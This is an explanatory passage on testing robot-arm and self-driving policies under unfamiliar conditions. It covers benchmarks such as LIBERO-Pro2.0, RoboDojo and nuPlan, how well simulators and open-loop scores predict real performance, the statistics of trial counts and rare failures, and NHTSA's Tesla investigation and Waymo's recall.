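The few real-robot results are mixed. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues moved the object and lowered the table together, and their version of π0 still succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. In the earlier study by Gao, Xie and colleagues, a different policy mostly failed when the object's position and the table's height were both new. There were too few trials to tell whether the difference came from the policies, the tasks or the sizes of the changes.

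### Training on the shifts

A benchmark can also test whether policies trained to handle a kind of shift on some tasks can handle it on others. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 further on 800 standard recordings and 800 recordings with five kinds of shift. The shifted recordings came from tasks outside the evaluation set. The paper then tested the model on the eight evaluation tasks with the same kinds of shift.

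| Kind of shift | π0.5 | After training on shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a new position | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Destination in a new position | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle on the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera in a new position | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Robot in a new position | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

Improvement on obstacles accounts for almost 70% of the gain in the average. π0.5 had presumably been trained on few recordings in which the arm went around something, but with ten recordings per task it learned a detour that it could use on other tasks. The gain for cameras was small, perhaps because each new camera position requires a new relation between image and movement, whereas a detour is much the same everywhere.

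These figures show only a narrow form of learned robustness. The policy had already met the same kinds of shift on other tasks, and the standard recordings covered all 40 original tasks, including the eight in the evaluation. The comparison is also with the original π0.5, not with a copy given the same amount of extra training on standard recordings. Such a copy might have improved a little too. That is unlikely to explain the rise from 19.8% to 96.3% on obstacles, but it could explain some of the smaller gains.

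### Tests that are too easy or too hard

When most policies pass a benchmark, it becomes *saturated*, meaning its scores do little to distinguish them. In the nominal trials of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, for example, 12 of the 17 policies scored above 90%. Adding shifts can make a saturated benchmark useful again. So can increasing the size of a shift in stages, as Zhou and colleagues did when they moved the objects in LIBERO.

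*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses harder tasks, 42 in simulation and 18 on real two-armed robots. They test precision, memory, long sequences and new instructions as well as new scenes. In the results of 3 July 2026, the best of 30 policies in simulation, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, succeeded in 8.80% of attempts on average. Human experts controlling the simulated robot succeeded in 76.03%, so the tasks are possible. On the real robots, the best of ten policies, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, while human operators always succeeded.

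A policy that scores near 100% on one benchmark can fail almost completely on another. OpenVLA-OFT had a nominal success rate of 97.1% in LIBERO-Pro2.0 and 0.02% in RoboDojo's simulation. For MolmoAct2, the figures were 97.2% and 0.38%. RoboDojo's team trained the policies on its own recordings, so the gap reflects different training as well as harder tasks.

Very low scores also cause problems. For 12 of the simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues ran half the attempts in standard scenes and half in scenes with random backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter. They scored each attempt out of 100, with credit for partial progress, and calculated what share of its standard-scene score each policy lost in the randomised scenes.

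| Policy | Standard scenes | Random scenes | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 21.98 | 1.57 | 92.9% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.25 | 6.98 | 67.2% |
| RDT-1B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 64.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.03 | 0.06 | −100% |

The relative change in a policy's score between standard and unfamiliar scenes is meaningful only if its standard score is well above zero. Otherwise, only the absolute scores are meaningful. RDT-1B lost a smaller share of its score than Spatial Forcing, and OpenVLA-OFT doubled its score in unfamiliar scenes, but neither RDT-1B nor OpenVLA-OFT could do the tasks in standard scenes. The comparison between the two leading policies is sound, since they scored almost equally in standard scenes. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training in the spatial layout of scenes, kept over four times as much of its score as the other. The random scenes changed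 several things together, so the test cannot show which change lowered the scores.

Partial credit makes it possible to compare policies that rarely finish a task. On the real robots, π0.5 never filled a pen holder but scored 28 out of 100, so it was completing some of the steps. However, different behaviour can produce the same score. A robot that always completes half of the steps would score 50, and so would one that completes the whole task half of the time and none of it otherwise, but only the second would ever finish the task. The score also depends on how the designers divide the task into steps and how many points they award for each. A partial score should therefore appear alongside the success rate, as it does in RoboDojo, and not replace it. RoboDojo also has three people score every real-robot trial without knowing which policy they are watching, since scoring partial progress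 takes more judgement than scoring success.

### What was in the training data?

All of these tests depend on knowing what a policy was trained on, and for many current policies nobody outside the developer knows. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested the official releases of 17 policies and warns that they may have encountered the eight evaluation tasks before. "Held out" therefore means only that the tasks are absent from the benchmark's own training set. The results are best read as success under new shifts on tasks that may be familiar.

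Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by supplying 3,500 simulated recordings as training data, none of which covers the eight tasks that test new instructions. The best policy's success rate on those eight tasks was 1.67%, compared with 79.75% for human experts. However, most of the policies had already learned from other robot data and web images, so some of the objects and movements may not have been new. Developers could also tune a policy to the published test scenes. RoboDojo checks submitted policies on hidden layouts to discourage this, but ranks them on the public ones.

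Training a policy from scratch on documented data would remove the uncertainty, but it may also remove the ability the test is meant to measure. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues trained OpenVLA's network from random weights instead of starting from a pre-trained model. The policy fitted the robot recordings but failed completely on the four unchanged tasks, so there was no baseline success from which to measure a drop.

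## Can recorded data or a simulator replace trials on the real system?

Trials on real robots are slow and those on real roads can hurt people, so engineers often test policies on recordings or in simulators first. In *open-loop evaluation*, the policy predicts an action for each recorded observation, and engineers measure how far that action is from the one the human took. The predicted action doesn't affect the next observation, which also comes from the recording. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy controls the real machine or a simulated one.

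A policy can have a low open-loop error and still drive badly. Suppose two policies are each wrong about the car's heading by one degree at every step, but one alternates between left and right while the other always errs to the left. Their average errors are equal. At 10 metres per second, the first car stays close to the middle of its lane, while the second is about 1.7 metres off after ten seconds if it never corrects course. The recording cannot show whether the second policy would correct course, because a person kept the car in its lane throughout.

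An average also gives little weight to rare mistakes, such as a wrong turn that affects a dozen images out of thousands, and it doesn't reflect the consequences of a mistake. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that the error can be the same whether a car merges into an empty lane or one where another car is alongside.

### Forty-five steering networks

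In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, while an expert program supplied the throttle and brake. They compared each network's error on recordings with its success rate over 25 drives. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success rate had a magnitude of only 0.39, which means that a linear fit would account for about 15% of the variation in success rate.

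Two of the networks had the same squared error in the unfamiliar town, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of its 25 drives and the other completed 14. In another pair with similar errors, one network drove well and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Their predictions on the recording looked similar except for one large, brief error in a turn.

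The correlation of 0.39 covers only the half of the networks with the lowest errors. Leaving out the rest narrows the range of errors, which tends to lower the correlation. But engineers usually choose between networks that already have low errors, so this is the more useful figure.

Better test recordings raised the correlation more than better formulas did. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included random disturbances to the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when they included images from two side cameras, which faced 30 degrees to the left and right. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, the side-camera images resemble the view from a car that has gone off course, so they test whether the policy would steer back. With the front camera alone, the best formula reached 0.65. It counted how often the network confused left, right and straight ahead, regardless of the size of the error.

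The formulas predicted closed-loop performance less well on harder roads. Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of a driving network on CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 kilometres. They measured closed-loop performance with the *driving score*, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The left-right-straight formula had a correlation of only 0.22 with this score.

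Their own formula, which gives more weight to errors made where the network is uncertain, reached a correlation of 0.69. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times with random units switched off and measuring how much its predictions varied. They had also created some of the 82 variants by switching off units while the network drove, so the formula used the same technique that made some variants drive worse. However, the correlation rose to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks instead, so the gain does not seem to depend on that overlap.

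### A planner that ignores other cars

Open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank planners in opposite orders. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over the next 8 seconds. Its closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulations and depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

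| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM: a hand-written rule that follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car in front | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open: a small network that receives only the lane's centreline and the car's own recent motion | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver: a larger network that receives a detailed description of the scene | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed: simulates 15 variants of IDM and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
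| PDM-Hybrid: PDM-Closed plus a network that adjusts the later part of the plan | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's recorded path | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it had no information about other vehicles. A driver's path over a few seconds apparently depends mostly on the car's motion and its lane. In one closed-loop example, PDM-Open's errors accumulated until the car left the road. In the same scene, IDM drove safely but had a very poor open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver.

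A planner's open-loop score can improve without any change in how the car drives, as PDM-Hybrid shows. The simulated car uses only the first two seconds of each plan, and PDM-Hybrid's network changes only what comes after that. The network therefore raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without affecting the driving.

Closed-loop scores can also be biased. PDM-Closed picks its plans with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic also follows IDM. This advantage looks small in the results of Dauner and colleagues, since IDM still scored 76 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths. Replayed traffic has a different fault. *NuPlan* (2021) notes that cars that cannot react may drive into the car under test. The human driver's path scored 94 with replayed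 traffic but 80 with IDM traffic, presumably because the other cars no longer did what the human had been responding to.

All of these planners also received an accurate map and the exact positions of other road users, so their scores don't measure how a camera-based policy would cope with rain or darkness.

### Between a recording and a simulator

Newer benchmarks use real camera images but also simulate some of the consequences of the policy's actions. In NAVSIM v1, the policy plans once from recorded images, and the benchmark then simulates the plan for a few seconds while other cars follow their recorded paths. The score, PDMS, combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as open-loop evaluation, because the policy never observes the result of its plan.

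According to *NAVSIM* (2024), PDMS agreed better with closed-loop scores than nuPlan's open-loop score did. The agreement improved further when the closed-loop simulations lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as one would expect if much of the remaining gap came from errors that compound later in the drive.

NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage, in which the policy plans again from synthetic images that depend on where its first plan took the car. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the first version always started from the expert's position, so it could not reveal compounding errors or causal confusion. Two stages can test whether a policy starts to correct a small deviation, but not whether the car would still be on the road a minute later.

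Bench2Drive runs closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, on 220 routes with 44 kinds of interactive situation. CARLA's images are computer graphics, so a camera-based policy faces a shift in appearance even if the test changes nothing else. AlpaSim, another closed-loop simulator, uses neural networks to render realistic camera images.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive. Across seven driving methods, the distance between predicted and human paths did not correlate with the closed-loop driving score. With only seven methods, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be unlikely by chance, so this result is weak on its own, but it fits the earlier studies. PDMS correlated positively with the driving score, although the two ranked some methods differently because of the trade-off between safety and progress. Aich and colleagues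 also found that PDMS predicted closed-loop driving less well in CARLA than in nuPlan. Such a score can help an engineer discard bad policies but is a poor way to choose between two good ones.

### Predicting traffic under chosen shifts

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of unfamiliar conditions. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, do this for *trajectory prediction*, the task of forecasting where road users will go next. They collect no new data. Instead, they sort about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo by a chosen property, train models on most of them, and test the models on scenes from one end of the range. A random split serves as the control. These are the average changes for five models between familiar and held-out scenes:

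| Held-out scenes | Error in final position | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Scenes with the most irrelevant road users, after deleting those road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| The most safety-critical scenes | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layouts, mostly simple and straight | +13.0% | −5.4% |

Each model predicts six possible futures, and the position error is measured only on the one that ends closest to the truth. A "collision" means a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's recorded path. Of the three chosen shifts, the safety-critical scenes increased the collision rate most but the position error least, so position error alone would have understated their danger.

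The two measures also rank the models differently. In the safety-critical scenes, Wayformer had a lower final error than AutoBot (2.4 metres against 3.3) but a higher collision rate (6.6% against 3.2%). The collision rate can also be misleading. A baseline that received no information about the road or other road users had a final error of 11.3 metres, yet its collision rate of 5.3% was lower than Wayformer's, possibly because a path that leaves the road can miss all the other road users.

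Engineers can use a prediction test to find the conditions in which a planner will get worse information. The test cannot show whether the car would brake in time, because that depends on which of the six predicted futures the planner acts on and how much room it leaves. The other road users in a recording also cannot react to the car. A planner may not need good forecasts. PDM-Closed assumed that every other road user would keep its current speed and direction, yet it had one of the two best closed-loop scores on nuPlan.

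### When does a simulator agree with reality?

For robot arms, the usual substitute for real trials is a closed-loop simulator. Researchers check the simulator by running the same policies in it and on the real robot. SIMPLER (2024) is an early example. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes SIMPLER as a study of paired simulated and real tests, but notes that SIMPLER covers a limited range of robot abilities.

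Two measures of agreement are common. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. The *Spearman correlation* uses only the rankings, and equals 1 when both tests put the policies in the same order. An invented example with four policies shows what each can miss:

| | Real robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 20% | 2% | 1% |
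| Policy 2 | 40% | 4% | 2% |
| Policy 3 | 60% | 6% | 3% |
| Policy 4 | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| Pearson correlation with reality | | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Spearman correlation with reality | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both simulators identify the best policy. Simulator A scores perfectly on both measures but understates every success rate by a factor of ten. Simulator B gives the right success rate for policy 4 but makes policy 3 look almost useless. An engineer therefore cannot read a real success rate off a simulated one, even when the correlation is high.

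### Four policies and eight tasks

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks for testing policies trained on real recordings. It separates training from testing better than benchmarks that use the same simulator for both. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts.

Four of the policies also had ratings from RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots. The two benchmarks ranked the four identically, for a Spearman correlation of 1.00, while the Pearson correlation was 0.68. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. The ranking also follows the order in which the papers on the four models appeared, so it was easy to guess. Ranking several policies of similar age and quality would be a harder test.

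X Square Robot, which makes robots and trains policies for them, tuned a simulated arm until it followed the real arm's recorded movements to within millimetres, and rebuilt a real test booth in simulation. To check the simulator, it ran one policy, trained only on real data, on eight tasks in both settings. On the five general tasks, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.96 for success rates and 0.99 for partial progress. With the three precision tasks included, the correlations fell to 0.74 for success rates and 0.84 for partial progress, and the company uses the 0.84 as its headline figure.

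This measures whether the simulator correctly predicts which tasks are hard for one policy, whereas the comparison in *RoboLab* measures whether a simulator correctly predicts which policy is better. Comparing the 0.84 with the 0.68 therefore doesn't show which simulator is more realistic.

The results on individual tasks are more informative than the correlations. The policy had similar success rates at putting a spoon in a bowl, 100% in real trials and 80% in simulation, but the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated robot needed about ten tries in nearly every run. When placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. A failed attempt in the simulator could fold the legs of the glasses, a situation absent from the policy's training data. The policy could not recover from this, so a small inaccuracy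 in the simulator became a large one.

Simulators can also hide how long a controller takes to make decisions. X Square Robot let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, control the simulated robots by writing movement commands. It succeeded in 36.2% of attempts in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 34.3% for the company's best robot policy. However, it took over 30 seconds for each decision, and the simulation was paused while it computed. On a real moving turntable, an object would keep moving during that time.

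Neither study tested whether a given shift lowers success by the same amount in simulation and in reality, which is the most important comparison for out-of-distribution testing. The success rate of X Square Robot's best policy fell from 53.9% in familiar simulated conditions to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones, but the comparison with reality took place only in the booth, so it does not show that the drop would be about 20 points on a real table. Yang and colleagues compared overall scores with reality, not the effects of individual shifts. In their simulator, π0.5 still succeeded in 85% of trials on two simple tasks after the external camera moved. When Gao, Belkhale and colleagues moved the camera in their real sink scene, three policies succeeded in only 13% of trials. Both results may be right, since the policies, cameras and movements differed, but only paired trials with the same shift could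 confirm the simulated figure.

### Simulators learned from recordings

A *learned simulator* replaces hand-written physics with a network trained on recordings. A video model, for example, takes the current camera image and the policy's action and generates the next image, which goes back to the policy. Google DeepMind has tested its Gemini Robotics policies this way with its video model Veo. Nobody has to build the scene by hand, so an engineer could test the cup arm with a green cup by starting from an edited photograph.

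However, the video model also has to generalise. Suppose the gripper's two fingers each press on the cup with 5 newtons of force and the coefficient of friction is 0.4. Friction can then support 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 4 newtons, the weight of about 410 grams. A physics simulator will show a 600-gram cup slipping even if every recorded cup weighed 400 grams or less, because weight is a term in its equations. But if the true coefficient is 0.3, the limit is about 310 grams, and the simulated gripper will hold a 400-gram cup that the real one drops.

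A video model has no such equation. If it has learned from successful demonstrations, in which the cup almost always stays in the gripper, it may show the 600-gram cup staying there too. The simulated success rate would then be too high in the condition being tested. Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score makes this overestimate worse, just as a planner tends to choose plans whose value its model overestimates.

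However, a simulator's training data may cover conditions that the policy's does not. Large amounts of ordinary video, for example, may include green cups and dim kitchens even if the robot has never encountered them. I would therefore trust a simulator trained on such video more for changes in appearance than for changes in weight or friction, which a camera often cannot detect until something slips.

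An engineer can check whether a simulator predicts the effect of a shift by running some real trials under that shift and comparing the performance drops. If success falls from 90% to 60% on the real arm and from 70% to 40% in the simulator, the simulator predicts the 30-point drop correctly even though its success rates are wrong. If the simulated rate stays at 70%, the simulator does not reproduce the effect. The check applies only to the kind of shift tested, so a simulator that passes for new colours still needs to be checked for heavier cups.

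## How many trials are needed, and how are rare failures found?

Researchers measure success rates and performance drops over a limited number of trials, so luck affects the results. An arm that picks up the cup in 9 of 10 trials might have a *true success rate* of 90%, meaning it would succeed 90% of the time over an unlimited number of trials in the same conditions. But an arm with a true success rate of 70% would also succeed in at least 9 of 10 trials about 15% of the time.

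### The exact interval

A *confidence interval* is a range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. The Clopper–Pearson method calculates one from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in independent trials. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses these probabilities directly instead of approximating them.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 63 of 70 rollouts, or 90%. The lower end of the interval is 80.5%, the true rate at which a policy would get 63 or more successes only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 95.9%, the rate at which it would get 63 or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of experiments.

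| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 45 of 50 | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 63 of 70 | 80.5% to 95.9% |
| 927 of 1,030 | 88.0% to 91.8% |

The last two rows come from NVIDIA, whose researchers built the RoboLab benchmark. The last row has almost 15 times as many rollouts as the one above it, but its interval is only about four times narrower. An interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving the width takes about four times as many rollouts.

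A policy that never fails in testing can still have a substantial failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a robot arm that picks up 1,000 cups a day would drop about ten of them daily.

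Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, because the upper limit on the rate after n such trials is about 3/n. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the total needed rises to about 47,000 trials.

### Why comparisons need more trials

Comparing two policies takes more trials than evaluating one, because both results contain random error. About 62 trials are enough to estimate a true success rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points. Estimating the difference between two policies with that success rate equally precisely takes about 123 trials of each, or four times as many in total.

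The difference an engineer wants to detect is also often small. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, an engineer needs about 200 trials of each. If the rates are 90% and 85%, about 680 of each are needed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments on real robots typically have only 10 to 60 trials per setting. With 50 trials of each policy, a standard test would detect the difference between 90% and 80% less than a third of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" from so few trials is therefore poor evidence that two policies are equally good.

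Measuring a performance drop also means comparing the same policy in two sets of conditions. The cup arm in the earlier example succeeded in 45 of 50 trials at a familiar table height and 30 of 50 at a new one. The measured drop is 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 14 to 46. The engineer can be fairly sure that the new height lowers the success rate, but not by how much.

### Stopping early without cheating

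Conventional tests require the engineer to fix the number of trials in advance and analyse the results once. Looking sooner, or adding more trials if the result is unclear, increases the chance of a false conclusion. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the engineer runs a test with a 5% error rate after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 trials of each, stopping as soon as one policy looks significantly better. The overall chance of a false conclusion rises to about 14%, because a random difference could look significant at any of the five checks.

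A *sequential test* allows repeated checks while keeping the total chance of a false conclusion within a limit. A crude version divides the limit between the checks, so five checks at 1% each keep the total to at most 5%. This makes each check stricter than necessary, because the later checks reuse data from the earlier ones.

Snyder and colleagues developed a more efficient test called STEP. It runs the two policies in pairs of trials and tracks each policy's successes and the number of pairs so far. A decision rule uses these counts to determine whether to declare the new policy better, declare the old one better, or run another pair. The method makes the sets of counts that end the test as large as possible while keeping the error rate within the limit for all true success rates at which the new policy is no better.

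The rule must also set how much of the permitted error to use early. Using more early allows a quick decision when one policy is much better, but leaves less for closely matched policies, which need many trials. The engineer sets the error limit and the maximum number of trials beforehand. If the evidence is still unclear at the maximum, the test ends without showing which policy is better.

In numerical simulations and real-robot experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests. The reduction was greatest when the policies were hardest to tell apart. In one comparison over several tasks, STEP needed more than 160 fewer simulated rollouts.

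STEP assumes that the starting conditions of each trial are drawn independently from the same distribution. An engineer who tests one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon violates this assumption if the light changes or the gripper pads wear. Alternating between the policies spreads such changes over both.

### Conditions outside the sample

A confidence interval covers only the conditions from which the trials came. If an engineer tests the cup arm 300 times in one kitchen, placing the cup at random each time, the trials sample 300 cup positions but only one kitchen. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate in that kitchen but not in others, however many more trials the engineer runs in the first.

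The overall success rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, describe a pick-and-place policy that succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions but only about 10% of the time when the table height changed by a few centimetres. If a share w of its work takes place at the new height, its overall success rate is

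(1 − w) × 65% + w × 10%

For the same policy, this gives about 62% if w is 5% and 37.5% if w is 50%. Testing can provide the 65% and the 10%, but w has to come from records of where the robot will work. If every test takes place at the normal height, more trials will only narrow the interval around 65%.

Random sampling from real use would eventually include unfamiliar conditions, but rare ones could take a long time to appear. In 300 trials, a condition that occurs 1% of the time appears three times on average, which is too few to estimate the system's success rate under that condition, and it has a 5% chance of not appearing at all. Engineers therefore also search for failures deliberately.

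### Searching with disturbances

*Adaptive stress testing* is one way to search for failures in a simulator. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A search program chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of another aircraft, while the controller responds as usual. The program scores each simulated run higher if it ends in or comes close to a failure, and lower the more improbable the disturbances were. It uses these scores to choose the next disturbances, and gradually finds more probable ways for the controller to fail.

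Suppose the cup arm drops the cup after either one hard push, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or three lighter pushes in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The three lighter pushes together have a probability of 1 in 125,000. The program adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives −6.9 for the hard push and −11.7 for the lighter ones, so it ranks the hard push higher. Without this penalty for improbable disturbances, the search might find only very improbable failures, such as the arm dropping the cup in an earthquake.

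The result of a search for rare failures depends on the simulator and on the probabilities that engineers assign to disturbances. For example, if they underestimate how often people bump into a table, the search will give too little weight to failures that begin with a bump.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

*Red teaming* means trying to find a system's weaknesses before they cause harm. Majumdar and colleagues built RoboART, which does this for camera-based policies without running the robot in the new conditions. It is hard to guess which changes will matter. For example, the policy that mostly failed at a new table height did about as well as usual when a person stood closer to the table than in its training data.

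RoboART starts with ordinary photographs from the robot's cameras. An image-editing model makes four versions of each photograph by following a written instruction, for instance to add a person or change the lighting. A second model, which can interpret both images and text, picks the version that best matches the instruction or rejects all four.

The system then compares the policy's embedding of the edited image (the list of numbers that represents the image inside the policy) with its embeddings of ordinary images, and flags the edited image as an anomaly if the distance to the nearest ones exceeds a threshold. The system sets this threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags equals the policy's normal failure rate. For a policy that succeeds 65% of the time, it flags 35% of ordinary images. If it flags 90% of the images with a changed table height, it predicts a 10% success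 rate at that height.

Because the embedding comes from the policy itself, a new tabletop colour should hardly change it if the policy ignores colour.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on real robots, with two diffusion policies and twelve changed conditions. The predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. If the trials were evenly divided, each real rate came from only about 20 of them. With 20 trials and a true rate near 50%, the measured rate is off by about 9 points on average. Some of the 10-point error may therefore be noise in the trials, but such noise is too small to explain the 19-point error. Predictions with errors of this size are accurate enough to identify a drop from 65% to 10%, but not to estimate the success rate a customer should expect.

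The predictions are accurate enough to guide data collection. When the researchers trained a policy further on recordings from the three conditions with the worst predictions, its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold in conditions for which they had collected no new data.

RoboART uses images from the start of each attempt, so it can miss problems that develop later. It also cannot reveal that a full cup will slip, because editing a photograph does not change the cup's weight. A related method, *embodied red teaming*, searches for instructions that a policy fails to follow. Majumdar and colleagues note that this method has been evaluated only in simulation.

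### Why a search does not give a failure rate

A search concentrates on conditions in which the policy fails, so the failure rate in its trials is usually much higher than in use. Suppose a search runs the cup arm 180 times in dim light, with 90 failures, and 20 times in normal light, with one failure. The arm failed in 91 of 200 trials, or 45.5%. If only 1% of its work is in dim light, the failure rate in use is about 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 5%, or 5.5%.

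This correction is valid only if the trials within each kind of light were chosen at random. If the search had concentrated on cups near the left edge because the arm often misses them in dim light, the 50% would also be too high for dim light in general. Some methods avoid this by choosing trials at random with known probabilities, then weighting each result by how much more or less often that trial would occur in use than in testing.

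A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The policy may be reliable, or the search may have missed the conditions in which the policy fails. The rule of three does not apply, because the trials were not random draws from the conditions of use.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher would take 3 / (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

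Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. The precision depends on the number of deaths recorded, and about 96 are needed. At the death rate of human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take about 400 years.

Less severe events provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Human drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still have rare, very serious ones.

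These calculations also assume that the software and the mix of roads stay the same. After a software update, the earlier miles count as evidence only if the update has not made the car more dangerous. The miles need to include the conditions being assessed, because a good record in clear weather does not show that a car can drive in fog.

### Tesla in poor visibility

Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) behaves in poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. It relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

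In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that conditions such as glare were impairing its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, and estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

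The investigation has not yet established a defect. NHTSA's July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes an "alleged defect", namely the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The latest official step, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions. After another crash on 13 October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as an engineering analysis.

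The regulator's documents do not attribute these crashes to gaps in FSD's training data, so blaming such gaps would be an inference. The July letter calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common", so the training recordings may well include them. Another possible cause is that glare hides the car ahead from the camera. More training data could teach the software to recognise glare and warn the driver sooner, but it could not restore what the camera failed to capture. The "data and labeling limitations" that the regulator mentions at Tesla concern the company's crash records, and the regulator believes they may have caused Tesla to under-report crashes.

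The nine incidents do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far FSD drove in poor visibility. The July letter includes a request for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode. With those figures, one could calculate crashes per mile of FSD use, but not per mile in fog or glare.

### Waymo in closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driverless robotaxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed. Waymo describes 13 such entries in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

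Twelve of the 13 entries took place on two days. Cars that run the same software and meet the same roadworks are likely to make the same mistake, so their trips are not independent trials. Treating them as independent would give an interval that is too narrow.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software on all its driverless cars by 29 June. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave these zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. The company had begun resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

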